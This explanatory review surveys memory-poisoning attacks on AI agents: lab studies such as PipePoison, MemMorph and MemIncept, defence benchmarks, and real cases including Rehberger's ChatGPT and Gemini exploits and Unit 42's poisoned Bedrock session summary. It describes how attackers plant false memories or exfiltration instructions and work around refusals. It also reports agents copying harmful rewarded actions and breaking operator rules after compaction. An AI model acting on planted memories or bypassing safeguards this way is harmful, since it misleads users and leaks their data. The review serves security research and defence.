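| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

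Every assistant was easier to poison when it saved its own memories than when a separate writer saved them. That writer received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so a false claim in the document could reach it only if the assistant repeated the claim. In the *MemPoison* tests, by contrast, the attacker's words went straight to the memory system. Whether a separate writer helps therefore depends heavily on what it reads.

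Whether planted content gets saved also depends on which model writes the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five small models. Across all six assistants combined, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory 24.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 63.8%. The more cautious models often saved nothing in borderline cases, so they would probably also fail to save some useful memories for honest users.

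The surrounding software also made a difference. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool in the style of ChatGPT, but far less when they used the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted saving the memories about harmful actions under more permissive set-ups, so its caution about them probably comes at least partly from training. When the models saved no memory, Sonnet had often refused openly, while the others had mostly just carried on with the user's task.

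The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the attack works on real products, but 24 of 25 isn't its overall success rate, because the researchers chose cases that had already worked.

### From 99.8% saved to successful attacks

The study's best-known figures measure different stages of the attack. GPT-5.5 saved planted false preferences and similar memories 99.8% of the time. The abstract also reports that poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of tests, counting only tests where the agent had already recalled the memory and the user's request was on a related subject.

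To measure recall and use separately, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the false memory instead of relying on the attack. If a model refused, they substituted the wording that a more compliant model had saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to save 43.5% of the memories about harmful actions even when asked directly, so its 60% figure partly reflects records it would not have written.

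The end-to-end figures are lower, and they vary much more between models:

| Memory and later request | Acted on, once recalled | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| False preferences etc., related request | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
| Harmful actions, related request | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
| False preferences etc., unrelated request | 0–6% | 0.0–1.0% |
| Harmful actions, unrelated request | 6–17% | 0.0–5.0% |

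The two measures differ widely for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It saved 6.5% of the harmful-action memories, the retriever recalled 94% of those the researchers had supplied, and the agent acted on 60% of the recalled ones. Multiplying the three rates gives about 4%. A reader who saw only the 60% figure would think the attack usually worked on Claude.

The sleeper attack gives an order, so a rule against taking such orders can stop much of it. The researchers used an automated search to improve a warning in the system prompt, and the share of false preferences saved fell from 99.8% to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi-K2.6. When they let the attacker adapt to the new prompt, the share rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero. These results don't carry over to pure selection attacks, which give no order.

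### The conflict between being saved and being recalled

A saved record is useless to the attacker if the retriever never finds it. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore reworded their false memories to resemble questions that users might ask later. In one example, they expanded a short statement of the user's opinion about a company's refund policy into a longer sentence that touched on several kinds of refund complaint. The longer version resembles more queries, but it also gives the memory writer more text to cut.

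Zang and colleagues measured this conflict using four published attacks that work through outside content, including the sleeper attack. They ran 100 cases on each of four memory systems. Tuning the text for recall reduced write success from 59.4% to 47.3%. The added phrases competed with the false claim, so the writer was more likely to drop the claim.

The memory writer's rewriting then undid some of the attackers' tuning. The retriever found the attackers' original text 93.1% of the time when the researchers put it directly into the store, and 77.9% of the time after the memory writer had processed it.

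In the mapping library example, an attacker who expects questions about new laptops might surround the false mirror's address with remarks about setting up laptops. The writer could then save a note about laptop set-up and leave out the address, so the agent later recalls a harmless note. Or the writer could save only the address, leaving the agent with a harmful note that it may never recall because it doesn't mention laptops.

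### PipePoison

Zang and colleagues designed an attack called PipePoison around this conflict. The attacker runs complete memory systems on their own computers, checks whether a draft of the planted content fails to be saved, retrieved or used, and revises it to address that failure. The attacker needs no access to the victim's agent.

The researchers tested it on 12 combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems, with 1,000 harmless records in each store. Some of those records contained the true answers to the test questions. When the attacker had prepared the attack on the same combination the victim used, the agent saved the false claim in 76.1% of cases on average and acted on it in 73.4%. The 12 end-to-end figures ranged from 66% to 80%. Without the planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases.

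Retrieval success was 94.2%. This is higher than write success because it counts any record that came from the attacker's text, including those that had lost the false claim, so it isn't conditional on a successful write. Comparing the other two figures shows that, of the 26.6% of attempts that failed, about nine in ten failed because the agent didn't save the false claim intact. When the agent did save it intact, the attack nearly always worked.

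Simpler versions of the search show how much the conflict matters. On one of the combinations, a version scored only on whether the whole attack worked reached 43%. Scoring the three stages separately, as if they were independent, raised this to 52%. The full method, which optimizes a later stage only once the earlier ones are succeeding, reached 73%.

An attacker doesn't have to know which system the victim uses. PipePoison succeeded in 58–74% of cases on systems the attacker hadn't prepared for. When the researchers let the search continue until it met a stricter target, success rose to 91% on the known system but fell to 46–58% on unfamiliar ones, because the text was fitted more closely to how the known system writes memories.

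The other attacks in the comparison did worse, with the best averaging 54.3%. MINJA averaged 48.2%, and on Mem0 with one of the frameworks it reached 51%, against 3% in the *MemPoison* tests. Zang and colleagues rebuilt MINJA to work through outside content, rehearsed it on a local agent, and counted any output that met the attacker's goal. *MemPoison* tested a different text with a different task under the same name, so both results can be correct, but the two percentages shouldn't be compared.

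### More search results, fewer planted records

The writer's attention is limited, and this works in the defender's favour. By default, PipePoison's text reached the agent through a tool that returned three items. Zang and colleagues varied the number from one to ten in four set-ups:

| Measure | One item returned | Ten items returned |
|---|---|---|
| Write success | 75–83% | 52–61% |
| Retrieval success | 91–98% | 78–88% |
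| End-to-end success | 71–76% | 47–52% |

The writer was less likely to keep the attacker's claim when it had more material to choose from. Real searches often return ten or more results, so tests that show the agent only the malicious page probably overstate the danger of ordinary browsing. Those tests are more realistic for cases where a user asks the agent to read one particular page. About half the attacks still succeeded with ten items, and reading more pages can also expose the agent to other attackers.

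Increasing the memory from 100 harmless records to 3,000 barely changed how often planted content was saved, because the size of the store doesn't affect what the memory writer does with a new page. At the larger size, attacks still succeeded end to end 59–69% of the time.

### Eight defences against PipePoison

Zang and colleagues finally tested eight defences in the same four set-ups. The attacker didn't know about any of them.

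| Defence | How it works | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67–73% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes improbable text from tool results | Little change |
| Llama Guard | A safety classifier looks for malicious instructions | 59–63% |
| Dedicated detector | GPT-5.4 looks for attempts to manipulate memory | 51–57% |
| Cautious system prompt | Tells the agent to distrust recalled memories | 53–61% |
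| A-MemGuard | Compares several lines of reasoning to find bad memories | 51–57% |
| Provenance labels | Mark records from tools as untrusted, so the agent discounts them | 51–56% |
| Preference for newer records | Ranks old records lower as new ones arrive | 49–66% |
| Conflict resolution | Finds contradictory records and merges them | 41–48% |

None of the defences brought the attack's success rate below 41%. The perplexity filter looks for strange wording and Llama Guard looks for malicious instructions, but text that the agent chooses to save may contain neither. The cautious prompt and A-MemGuard, which act later, left writing and retrieval almost unchanged, so the planted record stayed in the store and could be retrieved again in another session.

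The preference for newer records depended on their subject. After 100 later sessions on unrelated subjects, the attack still succeeded in 57–66% of cases. When the sessions were on the same subject as the planted record, it succeeded in 49–59%, because the new records competed with the planted one for the same queries.

Conflict resolution did best, but the test favoured it because the stores already contained the right answers, which a false claim would contradict. A personal agent may have no right answer stored to check a false claim against.

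These figures also come from an attacker who did not try to get around the defences. Kimi-K2.6 saved ten times as many false memories once the sleeper attack was adapted to the model's new prompt, so a defence could look weaker against a version of PipePoison adapted to it. The comparison also leaves out how much each defence worsens results for honest users. In the *MemPoison* tests, the filter setting that stopped the most attacks also caused the assistant to give the most wrong answers.

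## How does planted content get recalled, and true content crowded out?

Most retrievers select only a few records per query, so a planted record that gets selected usually displaces a true one. An attacker can also benefit when the agent forgets, because a false claim is more convincing once the record that contradicts it is gone.

### Raising recency, importance and relevance

The *Generative Agents* score adds three terms, each from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has a true note about where to download the mapping library and a planted note naming the false mirror. The user asks the agent to set up the map project, and only one note will fit into the context. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

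| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True note, last recalled four days ago | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.71 |
| Planted note, same age, plain wording | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.51 |
| Planted note, saved just now | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.90 |
| Planted note, worded as an emergency | 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.11 |
| Planted note, worded like the user's request | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.81 |
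| Planted note, saved just now and worded as an emergency | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.50 |

The plain planted note ranks below the true note, but raising any one term is enough to put it ahead. In the last row, it beats the true note by a wide margin even though it is less relevant.

An attacker can gain an advantage in recency just by timing the planted note well, but the advantage fades. If the agent recalled neither note for five and a half days, the planted note's lead in recency would shrink from 0.39 to 0.2, and the two notes' total scores would be equal. But recalling a note resets its recency to 1, so if the agent recalls the planted note instead of the true one, the planted note regains its lead in recency for the next retrieval.

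A planted record's wording can raise its importance score. For example, a false report that the old download server was hacked sounds more important than a routine address. One dramatic record can also lower the scores of others, because the system rescales ratings across all stored records. If the ratings run from 2 to 5, a note rated 5 has an importance of 1. Adding a planted note rated 10 reduces that to (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.375.

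Of the three terms, the experiments below attacked only relevance. The rows on recency and importance show what the formula allows, not measured results.

### MemoryGraft and false records of success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploited agents' tendency to copy what had worked before. The attack planted false records of past successes in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. These records answered ordinary questions, such as how to check a data file quickly, with unsafe shortcuts like skipping the check and marking it as passed. Each record was tagged to indicate that its method was validated and safe.

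The agent's retriever ran a keyword search and an embedding search, took the top three records from each, and merged the two lists, so a planted record had to rank in the top three of only one search. Over 12 test queries, 23 of the 48 records returned (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 10 of the 110 in the store (9.1%).

However, the test favoured the attacker. Srivastava and He wrote the queries by hand, and the attacker's file supplied both the 100 harmless records and the 10 malicious ones. Planting the records also required the agent to run code from a project's README file, and an agent that runs a stranger's code faces more immediate risks than corrupted memory. The 47.9% measures only recall, not how often the agent copied a shortcut or whether the tags made it more likely to.

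Separate evidence suggests that agents copy actions that seem to have worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and put a history of past actions and feedback directly into the model's context. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had been well received told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

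These cases involved no attacker and no search, so they test only copying, while *MemoryGraft* tests only recall. The two rates can't be combined into an end-to-end figure because the agents and tasks were too different.

### Three records that changed the choice of tool

In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both recall and behaviour. They gave agents tasks that called for a cautious tool, such as one that diagnoses a faulty process, but also made a riskier one available, such as one that shuts down the server. Among 300 harmless records, the attacker planted three disguised as a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy. None contained an order to use the risky tool, but all three made it look like the sensible choice.

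On average, the retriever returned at least one planted record in 92.3% of tasks. Agents chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks across the ten models and three benchmarks. The often-quoted 85.9% is the highest of these 30 results, from Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark.

In these tests the researchers wrote the records straight into the store. When they delivered the records through conversation, so that Mem0 had to process them first, the success rate fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points. A short label in front of each claim, marking it as important or as a lesson learned, helped it survive Mem0's rewriting. Removing the labels lowered the success rate by another 8.2 points in one set-up, but by only 1.5 points when the records went straight into the store. This means the labels mainly helped the claims get saved. The experiment didn't test whether labels would raise an importance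 score. The attacker could also talk to the agent and run a copy of its memory software, which is more access than someone who only controls a web page has.

In the same set-up, the attack's success rate fell from 78.6% to 59.4% when the attacker planted three records of a single kind instead of using three kinds. Part of the reason was that the retriever returned a planted record in only 81.5% of tasks, down from 93.8%. If success had fallen only in proportion to recall, it would still have been about 68%, so the records were probably less persuasive too. A statistic, an incident and a policy that support the same conclusion look like independent evidence, even though one attacker wrote them all.

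When the store grew from 300 harmless records to 2,000, the attack succeeded less often, but still 43.1% of the time. The number of harmless records alone doesn't reliably predict safety. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), an attack with one malicious record among 100 harmless ones succeeded at least 91.7% of the time. As in document retrieval, adding material on other subjects does little to displace a planted record.

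### Records that are harmless one at a time

Each *MemMorph* record supports the attacker's choice, so a careful reviewer might notice one. When a language model audited the records, the attack's success rate fell from 78.6% to 54.9%. An attacker can make detection harder by spreading the argument over several records.

Suppose the agent's memory contains three notes: the mapping library's main server is slow, downloads from regional mirrors are common, and a mirror is available at a certain address. Each note could appear in an honest guide, but an agent that recalls all three may conclude that it should download from that mirror, which is the attacker's server.

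*MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automates this approach. The attacker sends the agent a set of ordinary-looking requests, which the agent saves. An automated search revises the set so that the saved records together lead to the attacker's outcome and each is close in meaning to what a victim is likely to ask. *MemIncept* reports that this worked far better than planting a single record and about as well as planting openly malicious records, and that filters and human reviewers had difficulty detecting the attack. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that learn from their own tasks, in which every task and every resulting experience looks harmless by itself.

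Such an attack can fail more easily because the agent has to save and recall several records instead of one. If each of three records had a 90% chance of being recalled, and the chances were independent, the agent would recall all three only 73% of the time. In practice the chances probably aren't independent, since records about the same subject tend to match the same queries.

Planted records can also support one another, like the pages in a link farm. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the attacker first adds forged accounts of the agent's reasoning, then adds more that cite the earlier ones as precedent, to fill the recalled context with apparent proof that a safety check has already taken place. This attack assumes that the attacker can write to the memory directly.

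### Memories ranked by learned usefulness

A system could try to resist such records by keeping track of which memories actually help. In *AdMem* (2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues give each piece of advice in an agent's memory a usefulness value between 0 and 1. Before acting, the agent states what it expects to happen. A second model, the critic, later marks the action as a success or failure, and the system adjusts the usefulness of all the advice it had recalled for that action. It ranks advice by a product instead of a sum:

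score = usefulness × similarity

Advice on the wrong subject now scores close to zero, no matter how useful it has been elsewhere, which fixes one weakness in the *Generative Agents* formula. The approach also seems to help honest users. AdMem solved 441 of 707 tasks, compared with 388 for an agent with no memory between tasks and 312 for one that collected workflows and never removed the bad ones. The tests don't show how much of the gain came from the usefulness score.

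New advice starts with a usefulness of 1, so that the agent will try it. This gives a planted entry the highest possible usefulness rating before there is any evidence about it. Suppose a true entry has a usefulness of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.8, so it scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A new planted entry with a similarity of only 0.6 scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 and ranks above it.

Failure should correct this, but it does so slowly. In AdMem's implementation, a failed action lowers the usefulness of each recalled entry by

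0.001 × similarity / (1 − usefulness × similarity)

For the planted entry, that is 0.001 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.0015. If the agent recalled it alone and failed every time, the entry would need about 47 failures to fall below the true one. If the agent recalled both, each failure would also lower the true entry's usefulness, by about 0.0018. After a failure, AdMem lowers the usefulness of every recalled entry, whether or not the agent followed it, and lowers it more for close matches. A bad entry could therefore stay ahead of a good one recalled with it.

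An attacker can avoid failure if the false advice seems to work, as the false mirror would if its software ran normally. Wang and colleagues warn that the critic judges success by reading text from the environment, so anyone who can shape what the agent observes may be able to shape the score that determines what it keeps. They did not test an attack, and the example above only applies their formula to invented entries. They also suggest starting new entries at a lower value, but then the agent might never try good advice. The influence limiter for recommender systems faced the same trade-off with honest newcomers.

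*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) uses a simpler score, which counts how often tasks succeed and fail when the agent has recalled a given memory. After 10,000 simulated tasks, the resulting ranking closely matched the memories' true usefulness (rank correlation 0.89). But the count doesn't show whether a memory caused a success. A planted record that the agent recalls mostly during easy tasks would get a good score without contributing anything.

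### Forgetting as a target

A usefulness score can also lead a system to delete good memories that it never recalls. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, split a memory's usefulness for a query into two factors:

usefulness = chance of recall × benefit if recalled

A memory's expected usefulness is its chance of being recalled multiplied by its benefit if recalled, so a memory with no chance of recall scores zero, however large its benefit would have been. On LongMemEval, 54% of the memories that the agent needed to answer the questions had no chance of recall. When the researchers estimated usefulness by removing memories from the store and watching the results, deleting memories based on those estimates worked no better than deleting them at random.

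This suggests that crowding out a true record could lead to its permanent loss. If planted records keep it out of the few recall slots, the system collects no evidence that it helps and may eventually delete it. AdMem removes rarely recalled entries, but only after they have been stored for 500 rounds of retrieval, which is at least 17 tasks at the 30-step limit used in its tests. Behnam and Wang didn't test an attack. Their remedy is to reserve some recall slots for randomly chosen memories, which gives a crowded-out record a chance to be recalled and shown useful, but would give a planted record the same chance.

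Overwriting a true record is quicker than crowding it out. Mem0's first design let the model delete records that new information contradicted, so a false notice that the official download server had moved could cause the model to delete the only record that would expose the notice as false. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) studies attacks in which earlier prompts insert false content into an agent's memory or overwrite what is there.

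Mem0 now only adds records, which prevents this but leaves outdated facts in memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes tests in which agents with add-only memories did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Agents that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. Developers therefore can't simply forbid deletion, but an attacker can exploit any rule for withdrawing old facts by imitating the conditions that trigger it.

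A size limit, like the one on Hermes's notes file, can also force the agent to discard notes. An attacker who got the agent to save several long, apparently useful notes could push out older ones without stating anything false.

Losing true records can change an agent's behaviour even when everything left is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents two different selections of equal size from the same pool of genuine experiences. They counted only questions that the agent answered properly both without memory and with the first selection. With the second selection, the six models tested switched to the undesirable answer on 52.4% to 84.3% of these multiple-choice questions and 66.0% to 91.3% of the open-ended ones.

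Giving the agents the full pool largely undid the damage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then answered 96.2% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 28.8% under the harmful selection. The order in which agents learned from the same experiences also mattered. DeepSeek kept the right answer in 42.1% of cases with a harmful order, compared with 77.5% with random orders.

Pan and colleagues chose the selections themselves, so these rates don't show how easily an outsider could cause the same losses. But they do show that checking each record for false statements isn't enough. Suppose an agent remembers three occasions when skipping a test saved time, but has forgotten the one when it caused an outage. None of its memories are false, but it is likely to draw the wrong lesson from them.

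### Are safety rules forgotten first?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that memory selection gradually removes safety rules. A rule against running a user's code outside a protected environment has little in common with most requests, so it gets low relevance scores. A system that keeps whatever helps with tasks will then tend to drop the rule and keep shortcuts. An attacker could speed this up by adding many near-copies of a safety rule until a clean-up process merges or deletes the original. Lin and colleagues call this "safety memory dilution" and acknowledge that there is little research on direct attacks of this kind.

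The argument is plausible, but the main evidence they cite doesn't establish it. That evidence is another experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% as it built up a memory of strategies over three rounds of programming tasks. But the agent started with no memory, so the drop came from the strategies it added, not from losing safety memories.

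Experiments on compaction, in which the system replaces a conversation with a summary, come closer. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then had them work until the system compacted the conversation. Across seven models, no agent broke the rule while the full text was in view, but agents broke it in 30% of tests after compaction. A check on five of the models also included attacks on the summary. In that check, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of tests when the summary left it out.

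Chen also showed that the missing rule caused the violations. With one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of tests, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The effect was much larger for a company's own rules than for general safety norms, such as not revealing private data, which models often follow from training anyway.

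Ordinary compaction caused most of this damage without an attacker. When Chen added bulk text to push the rule out of the summary, agents broke it in 26% of tests, slightly less often than with ordinary compaction. The added text therefore had no clear overall effect in this test.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found a similar pattern when an agent cleaned up an email inbox after being told not to delete anything without approval. The agent deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction.

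*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that an ordinary summarizer cannot recognize safety rules and condenses them at the same rate as the text around them. The two results above don't show that systems forget safety rules faster than other text either. Losing a rule may matter more, because an agent can often look up a missing fact but has no reason to look for a rule it doesn't know it has lost.

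These experiments also concern summaries of a current session, and a rule missing from a summary may still be in long-term memory, where a later search could find it. They support the claim that agents lose rules and then break them, but not the larger claim that long-term memory gradually loses safety rules because those rules seem less useful. To test the larger claim, researchers would need to fill a memory store beyond its limit, delete entries using its normal scoring, and compare the losses among safety rules with those among task notes of the same age.

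## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Companies have tried to plant promotional records in the memories of people's AI assistants, and security researchers have planted false ones in ChatGPT, Gemini and other products. Nearly all of these cases rely on telling the assistant to remember something, so they are closer to prompt injection than to a pure selection attack.

### The "Summarize with AI" button

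Some websites have a button that offers to summarize the page with AI. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. This works because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web link. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies had added a second request to the link, asking the assistant to remember the company, for example as "a trusted source for citations". The reader still gets a summary, but if the assistant also obeys the second request, it may favour the company in later conversations.

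For an attacker, hiding a request in a button's link has an advantage over hiding it in a web page, because the assistant receives the request where it normally receives the user's words. Training a model to ignore commands from web pages wouldn't obviously make it ignore this one. Readers could find the extra request by hovering over the button and reading the whole link, but most people probably don't.

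Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. They describe all the companies as real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Several prompts promoted health or financial websites, and one came from a security vendor. The most aggressive ones contained a whole sales pitch for the assistant to remember, including a list of product features.

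Some accounts misreport the 50 prompts as 50 companies. The AI-generated summary in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as "over 50". The entry also counts the harm as real, citing actual attempts that Microsoft had tracked.

But Microsoft counted only attempts. It gives no figures for how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request or how often a later recommendation changed. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

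The number of different prompts is also a poor measure of scale. A prompt sent to a million people counts once, and a button on a website doesn't count if nobody emailed its link. Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread", but this is hard to check because the company doesn't say how many links it examined in total.

The researchers traced the trend to freely available tools. One, CiteMET, is a software package with ready-made code for the buttons. In an earlier version of its post, Microsoft also named AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links for people who don't write code. The makers of such tools advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimization) that helps a website "build presence in AI memory". Companies that use them have the same motive as search spammers, and can now act on it by installing a plugin.

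Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has recorded a site as authoritative may trust the comments and forum posts on it too. A company that only wanted more recommendations could therefore make it easier for others to deceive its customers' assistants.

### False memories in ChatGPT

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, describes three ways for outside content to reach the memory. When a user referred to a Google document containing a list of false memories, ChatGPT saved every item. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT read the instructions but at first refused to use its memory tool. Rehberger got past this only a few times, for instance by combining the request to remember something with a request to draw a picture.

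Outside content could also make ChatGPT delete all its memories at once. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because the flaw let strangers change a user's stored profile and so affect every later conversation.

A month later, Rehberger showed OpenAI a more serious version, described in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Text on a website caused ChatGPT to save an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to an attacker's server. Because the instruction was in memory, the leak continued in every new conversation. In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app that Rehberger used in the demonstration.

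The fix stopped data from leaving the app by that route, but a website or document could still plant memories. In *ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security firm Radware, the user gave ChatGPT a file containing Radware's instructions. ChatGPT saved the instructions and then leaked data before answering each new question. The 2026 tests by Pulipaka and colleagues on the ChatGPT and Claude websites also show that the problem outlasted the products' early versions.

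### Waiting for the user to say "yes"

Google had made Gemini more cautious, and it generally would not use its memory tool while handling untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a conditional command, which MPBench later included as a separate class of attack. In the test described in Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the document was mostly ordinary text about Albert Einstein. Hidden instructions made Gemini end its summary by offering to tell the user more. If the user accepted, Gemini saved false memories, including that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. The user's reply made it look as though the user had requested the save.

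Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, the company explained that an attacker would first have to trick somebody into summarizing a malicious document. That is not much of an obstacle, since people often use assistants to summarize documents they didn't write. A better safeguard is the notice Gemini shows when it saves a memory. It links to the saved information, so an attentive user could spot the false entry and delete it.

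According to Techzine, Google had earlier blocked a way of leaking data through links in Gemini's answers without solving the underlying problem of delayed commands. OpenAI's fix had the same limit. Blocking leaks protects users' private data, but it wouldn't prevent the harm done when an agent relies on a false download address.

The Gemini case is also easy to mistake for a real attack. The OECD's entry describes Rehberger's demonstration, but its title, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), suggests that criminals used the technique.

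### A poisoned session summary

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came closest to attacking an agent's choice of what to save. In 2025 it built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents, and switched on its memory feature. At the end of each session, a model summarizes the conversation, and the service loads that summary into later sessions as part of the agent's system instructions. Developers can keep the summaries for up to a year.

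In the test, a user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained text invisible to human visitors. The text imitated the formatting that Amazon's software puts around a conversation, so the summarizing model treated part of the page as its own instructions and added the attacker's commands to the summary under an invented heading. The user saw nothing odd, because the hidden text had no effect on the live conversation. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

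The attack relied on commands, but a plain false statement might have worked too, because Amazon's default prompt for summaries told the model to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation". A summarizer that follows this rule strictly would keep a false fact without a command to do so. But the prompt also told the model to concentrate on the user's goals and the assistant's actions, so it might have left out a detail from a web page. Unit 42 did not test whether a plain false statement would work.

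Unit 42 considers the attack an example of prompt injection, an unsolved problem for language models in general, rather than a vulnerability in Bedrock. Unit 42 ran the test with Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, switched off. Amazon replied that customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails with the setting for prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that this and another built-in check can stop the attack it demonstrated. Neither company reports how well these protections would work against a false fact that contains no command. The detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the attacks without visible markers, so a filter that blocks Unit 42's attack could still miss a less obvious one.

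Some attacks reach memory while barely involving the memory writer. OWASP describes MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code that Cisco researchers found. A developer downloads a project and lets the agent install the software packages the project needs. Malicious content from the project then reaches the agent's memory and configuration, where it can affect other projects even after the computer restarts. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the agent's system prompt, so text in memory no longer has the system prompt's authority.

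### The Forcepoint travel assistant

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a scenario that does resemble a selection attack. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a company's AI assistant reading a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden near the bottom of the page falsely claims that a firm called ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves the claim and, a month later, recommends the firm to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

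This is an illustration, not an incident or a test on a real product. Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario" and includes a short demonstration program. The program contains no language model. It searches the page for a few fixed phrases, such as one about future travel tasks, and saves the text that follows them. It saves the planted claim because Faizan wrote it to look for those phrases, so the result doesn't show whether a real memory writer would do the same.

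Later descriptions made the scenario sound more like an established attack. On a promotional page, Forcepoint lists it under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". Faizan's hidden text includes an explicit command to remember the provider for future travel tasks. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* leaves out that command and describes a paragraph stating that the firm is the official provider and should always be recommended. Readers of that version could easily conclude that researchers had shown an assistant choosing to save a stranger's claim without being told to.

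### Attempts, demonstrations and harm

The reports by Microsoft, Rehberger, Unit 42 and Forcepoint don't identify anyone who lost money or data because of a planted memory. Microsoft's report begins with a hypothetical finance chief whose company commits millions to a fictional cloud provider on the advice of a poisoned assistant. As recently as November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) introduced the technique as something researchers were warning about.

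MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, makes a similar distinction in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In its July 2026 release, MITRE ATLAS (2026) rates memory poisoning as "demonstrated".

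That release came five months after Microsoft's study, which had classified the promotional links under the ATLAS entry for memory. MITRE's rating and Microsoft's classification are compatible if "threat actor" excludes ordinary businesses, as Microsoft's description of the companies implies. But the rating then depends partly on who makes the attempt. If a criminal group had sent the same 50 prompts, MITRE would have had a stronger case for the highest level.

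The ATLAS entry describes attackers adding memories through direct or indirect prompt injection, so a page that only states a false fact does not fit its wording well. The equivalent category in OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025), Memory and Context Poisoning, is broader. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary of the category, includes the gradual drift of an agent's stored knowledge through many small corruptions. A series of plausible false statements could cause such drift even if none of them contained a command.

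### Why a quiet attack would be hard to find

All the prompts Microsoft found contained a command such as "remember" or a phrase such as "in future conversations". Attackers may have had little reason to try anything subtler, since a plugin can produce an explicit command in minutes and some assistants still obey it. If assistants become better at refusing such commands, attackers will have more reason to use plain statements, much as spammers turned to link farms when search engines stopped relying on keywords.

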